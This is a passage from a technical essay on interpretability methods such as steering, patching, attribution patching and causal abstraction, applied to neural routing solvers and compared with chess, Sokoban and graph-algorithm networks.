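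*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such a route a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive for natural representations in a given context but becomes active under an intervention and influences the output. Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem, because the change may lie in directions that later layers ignore. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines how to tell these cases apart. An intervention can produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism that the model never otherwise uses, and the size of the departure from the natural range isn't enough to show whether this has happened.

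It would be more useful to measure the distance from each steered vector to the nearest vector of a real candidate at the same layer, and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring real vectors. The vectors of $a$ and $a'$ after layer 6 need the same check. The table omits them because it covers only steered nodes, but the choice depends on them.

### Moving the nodes themselves

Askari and colleagues' coordinate experiment, described earlier, avoids unnatural vectors by changing the instance. In LEHD, moving the nodes at horizons 2 to 5 closer to their predecessors on the alternative route shifted the model's preference towards $a'$. Moving the nodes apart or in random directions made no meaningful difference, nor did moving a node much further along the route. The effect of moving the nodes closer grew as the tour progressed.

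POMO also responded most when the nodes moved closer together, but its response was about the same size at every step. Its response may be weaker than LEHD's both because its scores are clipped and because the moved nodes make up a smaller share of its input. POMO's encoder always processes all 100 nodes, so four moved nodes are 4% of its input at every step. In LEHD's decoder, the same four are about 5% of the candidates when 80 are left and 40% when ten are left.

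The experiment shows that LEHD's choice is sensitive to where later stops lie. It can't locate a representation, because the move also changes the vectors of $a$ and $a'$ and the effect could reach the scores by any path. A solver that doesn't represent its future route could respond the same way if it took account of what surrounds each candidate.

Patching could combine the two experiments, which have opposite weaknesses. A researcher would run the model on the original instance and on the one with moved nodes, forcing both runs along the same route up to the decision. They would then take the four moved nodes' vectors after decoder layer 5 in the second run and copy them into the first at the same point. Both sets of vectors come from ordinary inputs. If the patch reproduced most of the change in the gap, the later nodes' own vectors would be carrying the influence at that depth. If it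 reproduced almost none, $a$ and $a'$ would probably have absorbed the information in earlier layers, and it would be hard to explain why steering after layer 5 works.

### A plan or a promising neighbourhood?

Luo and colleagues trained LEHD only to predict the next node in a near-optimal tour. To do this well, it has to take later stops into account somehow, so it would be surprising if their positions had no effect. How it represents those stops is disputed. Askari and colleagues write that the final decoder layers "encode explicit multi-step trajectories", meaning a particular sequence of stops. A simpler solver might instead score each candidate by its distance from the vehicle and add a bonus for every unvisited node near the candidate.

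Such a neighbourhood rule would explain much of the evidence. Moving later nodes towards $a'$ makes the area around it denser and raises its score. Moving a node ten stops away does nothing, since that node is usually far from $a'$. A push that makes the nodes around $a'$ look more attractive would also raise its bonus. But under this rule, moving the nodes apart should make $a'$ less attractive, and LEHD hardly reacted to that. A planner should also have found the longer route less attractive, so this result fits neither account well.

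The control with distant horizons doesn't separate them, because nodes far along the route tend to be far away in space as well. What is missing is a control with nodes that are equally close but not on the planned route. Mirror images provide them. Let $c$ be the current node, $\mathbf{u}$ the unit vector from $c$ towards $a'$, and $p$ a later stop on the alternative route. The point

$$p^* = c + 2\,[(p-c)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u}]\,\mathbf{u} - (p-c)$$

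is the reflection of $p$ across the line through $c$ and $a'$, so it is exactly as far from both as $p$ is. With $c$ at (0.5, 0.5), $a'$ at (0.6, 0.5) and $p$ at (0.65, 0.58), the reflection is (0.65, 0.42), and both points are 0.094 from $a'$.

A researcher would reflect every stop at horizons 2 to 5 this way, add the reflections as new nodes, and rerun the solver, since the extra nodes may change its routes. A state is usable if $a$ and $a'$ are still the top two choices and the route from $a'$ visits the nodes on one side of the line first and reaches the other side only well after horizon 5. The researcher would then shift the representations of the planned nodes in one run and of their reflections in another, using the same directions and strength. The first choice $a$ will usually be closer to one side, so it should lie on the planned side in half the states and on the other side in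 the rest.

If steering only the planned nodes changed the gap, nearness to $a'$ could not explain the effect, and the case for look-ahead would be much stronger. If steering either set changed it equally, the results would no longer be evidence for planning over the neighbourhood rule. They wouldn't disprove planning, because steering the reflected nodes might make LEHD adopt a different plan that also begins with $a'$. Swapping the horizons would then be the better test.

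The coordinate experiment also needs an exact solver as a control. Sometimes the best route through $a$ and the best route through $a'$ visit the same remaining nodes in opposite orders. These routes differ only in their connections to the current and start nodes, so moving the nodes in between changes both lengths by the same amount. In these states, a solver that compared whole routes would not change its preference, while the neighbourhood rule would still favour the denser side. Splitting Askari and colleagues' states by whether the true difference in length changed would show whether LEHD behaves more like the solver or the neighbourhood rule.

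The evidence so far suggests that LEHD represents some information about the next two or three stops, and that changing this information can influence which node it picks next. The probes for horizon 2 are accurate even when the nearest node isn't the next stop, and the size of the steering vector alone doesn't explain the effect of steering. LEHD could also represent an explicit, ordered plan of four or five stops, but no experiment has yet tested the order.

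### Directions for other constraints

The same method can test features other than future stops. Multi-attribute routing problems add constraints beyond capacity, such as time windows for arrival. If a probe on the encoder finds a direction that separates customers with tight deadlines from the rest, a researcher could add it to one customer's vector and measure the change in that customer's score. If the direction represents deadlines, the score should change much more when the vehicle would arrive close to the deadline than when it has plenty of time. A direction that only made customers more likely to be chosen in general would raise the score in both situations.

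Steering cannot make the network select a customer that the mask excludes because the vehicle would arrive too late, and training does little to make its scores for such customers meaningful. A direction for "can still be served" is therefore best tested on feasible customers that differ in how much time the vehicle would have to spare.

This test differs from input attribution, which ranks the inputs by their influence on a decision, for example by how steeply the score changes with each one. Researchers often check the ranking by changing the top inputs and counting how many decisions flip. A high count confirms that the decision depends on those inputs, as moving the later nodes did for LEHD. It does not validate a direction inside the encoder, because the network may use the same deadline through a different part of its vectors.

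## The same methods in chess, Sokoban and graph-algorithm networks

The steering experiment by Askari and colleagues builds on earlier research into game-playing networks, which also investigated whether a network represents its own future moves. That research is further along than the work on routing. In chess, researchers have traced part of a future move's influence to a single attention head, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to particular weights. In networks trained on graph algorithms, researchers can compare the mechanism they find with one that theory predicts.

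### Chess positions that need look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine searches through many continuations, but the policy network takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and it keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

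Many positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller and weaker network to find ones that probably do. They began with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the winning line a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. These filters left 22,500 puzzles. The "third move" in these puzzles is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

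They also used the weak network to choose donors. For each position they generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept a change if it reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by no more than 0.2. They then picked the remaining change that altered the weak network's probabilities least. The donor therefore differs from the original in a detail that matters for the best move but that simple heuristics mostly miss.

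Routing researchers could do the same with LEHD as the strong solver and an early training checkpoint as the weak one. They would look for states where only LEHD chooses the optimal next stop, then move one later node so that LEHD's choice changes but the checkpoint's scores barely change. This would select for look-ahead more directly than Askari and colleagues' filter for close decisions, because a close decision may not depend on later stops.

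### Squares and attention heads in Leela

Jenner and colleagues copied one square's vector at a time from the changed position into the original run. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged 0.55. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the third move's target in middle layers and the first move's target in late ones. One would expect this order if information about the future move feeds into the current decision.

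Comparing an effect with the largest effect elsewhere is stricter than comparing it with the effect at a random square, and would suit LEHD well. A researcher could patch each candidate's decoder vector in turn and compare the effect for a planned stop with the largest effect among candidates outside the plan.

Patching attention heads one at a time identified head 12 in layer 12 as important. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did much more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

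Other heads attend along the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks among the network's 360. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. This was meant to hide the consequences of the move but not the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

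Routing solvers have no close equivalent of rook heads, because a vehicle can go from any node to any other. Researchers can still remove a single attention weight, though. In LEHD's last decoder layer, they could zero the weight through which a candidate receives information from the stop planned after it. If that weight transmits the look-ahead information, removing it should undo much of the effect of steering that stop.

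The chess results also have a weakness caused by the puzzle selection. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Most effects were weaker when the two squares differed, and in those puzzles removing the other 4,095 weights of head 12 did more damage than removing the single one. Selecting hard puzzles therefore also favoured a particular kind of tactic. A filter for hard routing states could similarly favour, for example, states near the end of a tour.

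### Later work on the same network

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined this question in the same version of the network. It reports that information about positions up to seven moves ahead affects the output, and finds evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. It also finds that the look-ahead depends strongly on the position, so an average over many positions can misrepresent any one of them.

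*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela favours the right move at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead may have failed, or it may have worked and been overridden by something else in the network. To test which, the study repeated the patching and head ablations of Jenner and colleagues and measured whether they reduced the small probability the network still assigned to the right move. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead.

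A solver's mistake is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a mechanism. When LEHD chooses the wrong stop, a researcher could apply its final readout to the vectors from earlier decoder layers and check whether the optimal stop ever scored higher than the chosen one. A positive result would identify states worth patching, but a negative one would mean little because the readout wasn't trained on those layers.

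### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, which learned the game through reinforcement learning without an explicit model of its rules. DRC has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times per move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and this memory carries over from one move to the next.

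Linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. The probes did far better on DRC's memory than on the raw board. Giving them the eight surrounding squares as well barely helped, which suggests that DRC stores its plan for a square at that square.

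To test whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ is the memory at a square and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the probe's vector for answer $k$. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar length as the control:

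| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This measure is stricter than the change in logit gap that Askari and colleagues used for LEHD, because the agent must carry out a whole alternative plan and still finish the level. In routing, the counterpart of a level with two good routes could be a TSP instance with two tours of nearly equal length that split at the current node.

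The random vectors did surprisingly well. In layer 3, their success rate on the agent's route had a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have redirected the agent in most levels. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the long one. A routing study that tests a single random direction, or reports only the average over several, could easily miss this effect.

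DRC also differs from LEHD in having a memory, so an altered plan can persist, although Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" vectors at every step. An intervention in LEHD's decoder lasts for only one stop, so a researcher would have to steer it again at each step, with updated horizons, to make it follow an alternative plan.

### Accurate probes with little causal effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on DRC in difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. They call a plan causally represented if a simple probe can predict it and if changing the network's state changes the agent's actions as the probe predicts. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

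$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{p}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the state and $\mathbf{p}$ the probe's direction. Askari and colleagues instead raise every score by the same amount. If two nodes have scores of 2 and 9, a fixed push of 5 takes them to 7 and 14, while this edit with $\alpha = 10$ takes both to 10. It therefore avoids pushing a node that the probe already rates highly far beyond its usual range.

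The next table compares how well each probe predicts with how often an edit along its direction changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found. The best-case column counts a success if any alternative direction or choice worked without an obvious deadlock:

| Probe | Prediction, F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
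|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits made with it have less effect. Both are far behind the box-direction probe. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which activation directions DRC uses.

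Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in over 90% of their levels with the agent-direction probe, which seems to contradict Taufeeque and colleagues' 7.1%, but the tests differed in several ways. Bush and colleagues edited several squares in levels with a ready alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and edited only the current square, which left the old plan in the rest of the memory. When the agent is pushing a box, its direction also follows from the plan for the box. Routing studies could have the same problem if they steered only one of several planned stops.

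### From a plan to the weights that build it

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described DRC's own components instead of using probes. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, which form 32 channels, for a total of 96 across the three layers. They inspected every channel and found 59 that represent future paths of boxes or the agent, often with separate channels for each direction. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

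To test these labels, they erased a channel's stored value before each step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its values close to normal. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

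Directly changing the box channels altered the next action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using the box probe. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't clearly an improvement. For the agent's path, changing the channels altered the next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

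The weights between channels show how the plan forms. Some start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others, the plan extension kernels, lengthen a segment one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, favouring straight lines. Walls produce negative values that stop a path. These values can also spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another path take over. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

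Each part of this account makes predictions that a researcher can test by changing the weights or values involved:

- If certain weights let one direction suppress another, setting them to zero should leave both paths active. It did, in a level with two equally good routes.
- If negative values at walls cause backtracking, making them positive should prevent it. In an example level, the network then planned a path straight through a wall.
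- If extension weights keep paths alive, increasing them should help with longer paths. Multiplying them by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

A probe and a steering vector couldn't have led to the last of these experiments, because they can show that DRC represents a plan and acts on it, but not why a path stops growing. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and suppression in four other trained networks, so the account doesn't depend on one training run. It is less clear whether DRC performs a search. The 2024 paper reported, with low confidence, no sign that DRC evaluates several plans and picks the best. The later paper describes competing paths whose strengths work somewhat like values, but it found no penalty for length in those values. A shorter path usually wins because it connects to the target sooner.

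LEHD would be harder to describe in this way. DRC applies the same small set of weights at every square, so a connection from a square to its right-hand neighbour has a fixed meaning. LEHD's nodes have no fixed neighbours, and information passes between them through attention weights that change with every state. The individual dimensions of its node vectors may also be the wrong units to study. DRC's gates act on each channel separately, but LEHD's layers use a node's vector only after multiplying it by a matrix, so a feature need not line up with a single dimension. The hidden units of LEHD's feed-forward networks would be a better place to look for something like path channels.

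### Attribution patching

Patching $k$ components on $n$ pairs of inputs takes about $nk$ runs of the network, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. This is affordable for LEHD's 56 attention heads but not for every connection between them or for single neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $M$ is a measure such as the logit gap, $a_c$ the activation of component $c$ in the original run and $a'_c$ its value in the donor run, then

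$$M(a_c \leftarrow a'_c) - M \approx (a'_c - a_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c}.$$

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes with the component's activation, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant all the way to the donor's value. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass, as in training, gives all the gradients. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient at the component that receives the signal, so each score applies to a single connection.

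The estimate can be badly wrong when the response is curved. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the case in which the measure is nearly flat at the original input, so the gradient is too small even for an important connection. AM's clipped scores would cause this. Suppose a candidate has a clipped score of 9.9 and a patch lowers its raw score, before the $\tanh$, by 2. The slope at 9.9 is about 0.2, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.4. The clipped score actually falls to about 5.7, a drop of 4.2.

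Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on the way between the two inputs, $x$ and $x'$:

$$(a'_c - a_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}.$$

This takes $m$ times as long. In language models, the intermediate points lie between the vectors of two words and don't correspond to any real text. Routing has an advantage because a node halfway between its old and new positions is an ordinary input. The partial route must be the same at every point, or the masks will differ.

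Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared its estimates with exact patching and found only a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates too large by a factor of about two on average. For one extreme connection, the true effect levelled off as the activation moved towards the donor's value, which a linear estimate can't capture. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which takes curvature into account, and discusses a method that learns the typical errors from a few exact patches. In routing, it seems safest to shortlist components with attribution patching, then patch those exactly.

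### Recovering a known algorithm with MINAR

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, used these scores to find circuits, small sets of connections that account for a behaviour, in graph neural networks. In these networks, each node repeatedly updates its vector from those of its neighbours. Their main example learned two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source by repeating

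$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)}\,(d_u + w_{uv}),$$

where $d_v$ is the current distance estimate for node $v$, $w_{uv}$ is the length of an edge and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ contains $v$'s neighbours. The network trained on graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

To make each donor input, He and colleagues kept the graph's nodes and edges, set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the source's starting value with that of the other nodes. A neuron has one activation for every node, so they averaged each connection's scores over nodes, then over graphs, and took the absolute value last. They then added whole paths from input to output through the highest-scoring connections, so that the circuit could run by itself.

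The order of averaging matters when applying this method to routing. If a candidate moves closer in half of the pairs and farther away in the other half, the signed effects on the logit gap can cancel out, even for a neuron that encodes distance perfectly. Making all the edits in the same direction avoids this, as does taking absolute values before averaging over instances.

MINAR found a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a relative error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. Without the circuit, the network's error rose to 21,871. The circuit also matches the smallest one that earlier theoretical work had predicted. Four more training runs produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

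This is strong evidence for the circuit but weaker evidence for attribution patching. Ranking connections by weight size found the same ten, because training had already removed nearly all the others.

A second network learned to predict both the distance to a node and whether the node is reachable at all. It classified every test node's reachability correctly, so nothing in its results suggested a problem. But its 11-connection circuit was almost the same as the one for distance. The network computed reachability as

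$$-0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance}) + 2.6463,$$

which is positive when the internal distance is below about 9. It had learned a cut-off on distance instead of a separate search through the graph. A solver for the CVRP could likewise appear to track which customers share a route when it only applies a threshold to their distance, and a circuit could reveal this where a probe's accuracy would not.

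He and colleagues also tried a network trained on seven graph algorithms, which was less accurate and had 99,712 connections. They measured how often its predictions changed without the circuit, and how often they stayed the same with only the circuit. (The printed formulas swap these measures, but the captions are clear.) Circuits of at most a few thousand connections explained most tasks fairly well, and related algorithms shared many of them. However, a simpler score, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, often did as well as attribution patching or better. No theory predicts the right circuit for this network, so the interventions are the only evidence for these results.

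### What differs in route construction

The experiments in chess, Sokoban and shortest paths rely on conditions that routing only partly meets:

| | Chess puzzles | Sokoban | Shortest paths | Route construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where information sits | 64 fixed squares | Fixed grid squares | Nodes with given edges | Unordered nodes, fewer at each step |
| Correct decision | One winning move | Any sequence that solves the level | Exact distances | Next stop on the shortest route, often with close rivals |
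| Algorithm to compare with | Search by an engine | Search over known moves | Bellman–Ford, step by step | Exact solvers, too slow to run inside the network |

Researchers can easily average results over many boards because the squares are fixed, but in routing they can average only over roles such as "current node" or "stop at horizon 2".

Probe labels are less reliable when alternative solutions are almost as good. In a chess puzzle, the third move is nearly forced, so a probe that predicts another move is wrong. In a tour, swapping two neighbouring stops may add less than 0.1% to the length, so a network could represent one order and follow the other with little effect on tour quality. A fair equivalent of the chess filter would keep only states in which every route with a different stop at the step being probed is clearly longer.

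The lack of a suitable algorithm is the hardest of these differences to overcome. Shortest remaining routes do follow a rule much like Bellman–Ford's. If $V(c, S)$ is the length of the best path from node $c$ through all the nodes in $S$ to the start node $s$, then

$$V(c, S) = \min_{j \in S}\,\big[d(c, j) + V(j, S \setminus \{j\})\big], \qquad V(c, \varnothing) = d(c, s).$$

But the number of possible sets $S$ doubles with every additional node, so LEHD can't be following this rule on 100 nodes. With ten nodes left there are only about a thousand sets, so a researcher could compute every $V$ and check whether LEHD's decoder represents the values for its leading candidates. A researcher could also train a small solver on points that all lie on their convex hull, where the shortest tour follows the hull, and then use circuit discovery to look for a rule that is known in advance, as was done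 for Bellman–Ford.

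## Deciding whether a component carries a feature

He and colleagues could check their ten-connection circuit against theory, because they had trained the network on an algorithm whose smallest circuit was already known. Nobody has that advantage with a direction in a routing solver that seems to respond to the convex hull. The case for saying that it carries hull membership has to rest on several tests, which support different claims:

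| Claim | Test that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership is decodable from the component | On new instances, a probe beats both the raw coordinates and an untrained encoder | Whether the solver uses it |
| The component matters | Ablation changes scores or routes | Which of its contents matter |
| It matters through membership | Donors that differ in membership change the scores, while donors that differ only in position or density don't | Whether the change is the predicted one |
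| Exchanging membership produces the predicted decision | The patched solver makes the choice that a rule named in advance | Whether the rule holds elsewhere |
| The result is general | The same direction passes on other sizes and distributions without refitting | Whether other training runs agree |

A component can fail one of the first two tests and still pass later ones. The network may store hull membership in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or ablation may have no effect because another component supplies the same information. Failing a position control is more serious. If shifting a node sideways has the same effect as taking it off the hull, the component carries something other than hull membership, however large the effect.

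### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The fourth claim requires a rule that predicts decisions. Causal abstraction provides the framework. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks that intervening on a variable leads to the same output as intervening on the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory and uses it to describe patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders in the same terms.

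Suppose the rule is that the solver goes to the candidate with the lowest cost,

$$\text{cost}_i = d(c, i) - 0.03\,m_i,$$

where $d(c,i)$ is the distance from the current node and $m_i$ is 1 on the hull and 0 elsewhere. Candidate A is 0.10 away and inside the hull, and candidate B is 0.12 away and on it. Their costs are 0.10 and 0.09, so the rule picks B. Now take a copy of the instance in which B has just dropped off the hull, and put that copy's value $m_B = 0$ into the rule for the original instance. B's cost rises to 0.12 and the rule picks A.

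An interchange intervention does this to the rule and the network together. It takes a value from a source input $s$ and puts it into a run on a base input $b$. In the rule the value is $m_B$, and in the network it is the activation of the component $c$ that supposedly carries $m_B$. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two choices agree:

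$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{network's choice}\,(b_k \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(s_k)) \;=\; \text{rule's choice}\,(b_k \mid m \leftarrow m(s_k))\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues use this score to measure how closely a rule approximates a network.

A component can score high without carrying the feature. If the rule predicts no change for 90% of the pairs, and the network's choices already match the rule before any patching, then a component with no effect scores 90%. This is likely in routing, because one candidate is far ahead in most states. A fair test uses equal numbers of pairs where the choice should change and pairs where it should stay the same, so that a component with no effect scores 50%.

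### Learned alignments

Because a feature need not line up with a single dimension, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to exchange. With $P$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, the patched vector is

$$\mathbf{h}_b + PP^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b).$$

In DAS, the patch takes the part of the vector along $P$ from the source and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts $P$, with the network's own weights frozen, to make the patched outputs follow the rule as often as possible. Because DAS is trained on the effect of the patch, rather than on labels as a probe is, it is good at finding directions that change the output. The objections to DAS arise from this same ability.

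DAS uses a linear map, but causal abstraction doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if invertible maps can be arbitrarily flexible, some map aligns any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must give different hidden vectors, and every output must be reachable from some hidden vector. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the hidden vector, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and return a hidden vector that produces the required output, so the alignment can succeed even if the network doesn't compute those variables.

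The experiments agree with the theorem. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the recipient-name task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. The same could happen with routing models. An untrained LEHD still passes the coordinates along, so a flexible map could compute hull membership from them, and the network would appear to carry the feature.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. However, they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a partial remedy. Comparing the scores of the trained and untrained network, using maps of the same complexity, should be more informative than either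 score alone.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Even a single linear direction can mislead. Suppose a candidate's vector has two entries. The first is 1 for hull nodes and 0 for the rest, and the second is 0 for every node the solver ever sees. The score reads only the second:

$$\mathbf{h} = (m, 0), \qquad u = 4h_2.$$

Hull membership has no effect on this score. Copying a hull node's whole vector into an interior node changes $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the score stays at 0. Now exchange only the direction $\mathbf{d} = (0.71, 0.71)$, which lies halfway between the two axes. The hull node's projection on it is 0.71 and the interior node's is 0, so the patched vector is

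$$(0,0) + 0.71 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5),$$

and the score rises to 2. The patch seems to show that hull membership attracts the solver. In fact, the first entry supplied the difference between the nodes, the second supplied the influence on the score, and only the patch connected them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the first entry is disconnected (the output never depends on it) and the second is dormant (it could affect the output, but ordinary inputs don't vary it). They found a real case in GPT-2 small by training a DAS direction to carry the order of the two names in the recipient task. The table gives the fall in the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. The second column is for a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task,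 and the third is for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output:

| What they exchanged | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching the direction seems to produce half the intended effect, while patching the whole vector, which contains that direction, does slightly worse than no patch. In the residual stream the three figures are similar, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as faithful. They had to approximate the disconnected part in the residual stream, using only the heads known to read the name order. They also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

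Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They return to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used, which copies its input $x$ through three hidden values:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Makelov and colleagues consider the third value faithful. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of that direction is also disconnected, since raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 does not change $y$. When Wu and colleagues removed this part, the patched output fell to 1.8, so the direction that is supposed to be sound also fails the test for illusions.

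Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and the example's result depends on whether that vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to unit length would make the discrepancy larger, but it does the opposite, returning the output to 5. The output is also 5 for the illusory direction, $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. With a single output, the connected part of any direction is a multiple of $(0,2,1)$, so after rescaling, the test always applies the same patch and can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. LEHD's linear readout has the same form in the TSP, so removing the disconnected part is useless as a test there, and the whole vector is the one to compare.

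Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward layer had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, in effect, that a component that consistently shifts half of the logit difference is important, since three such components together would reverse the answer. Low accuracy also doesn't explain why patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer.

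The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direction that works is a useful finding for anyone who wants to control a network's output, whatever its ordinary role. But to show what a component carries when the solver builds a route, researchers also need evidence that the direction matters in unpatched runs. Makelov and colleagues concede that the whole vector may instead have no effect because it holds two real influences that cancel, and that the patch separates them. They think this unlikely, since it would have to be true of almost every feed-forward layer between two parts of a network that exchange the feature.

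### How large an effect should be

The illusion is the extreme case of something more common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with an exchange of the whole vector at the same place, which involves no learning and so can't overfit. Let $\boldsymbol\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction in which the output rises fastest. The effects of the whole vector and of one unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ are approximately

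$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol\Delta).$$

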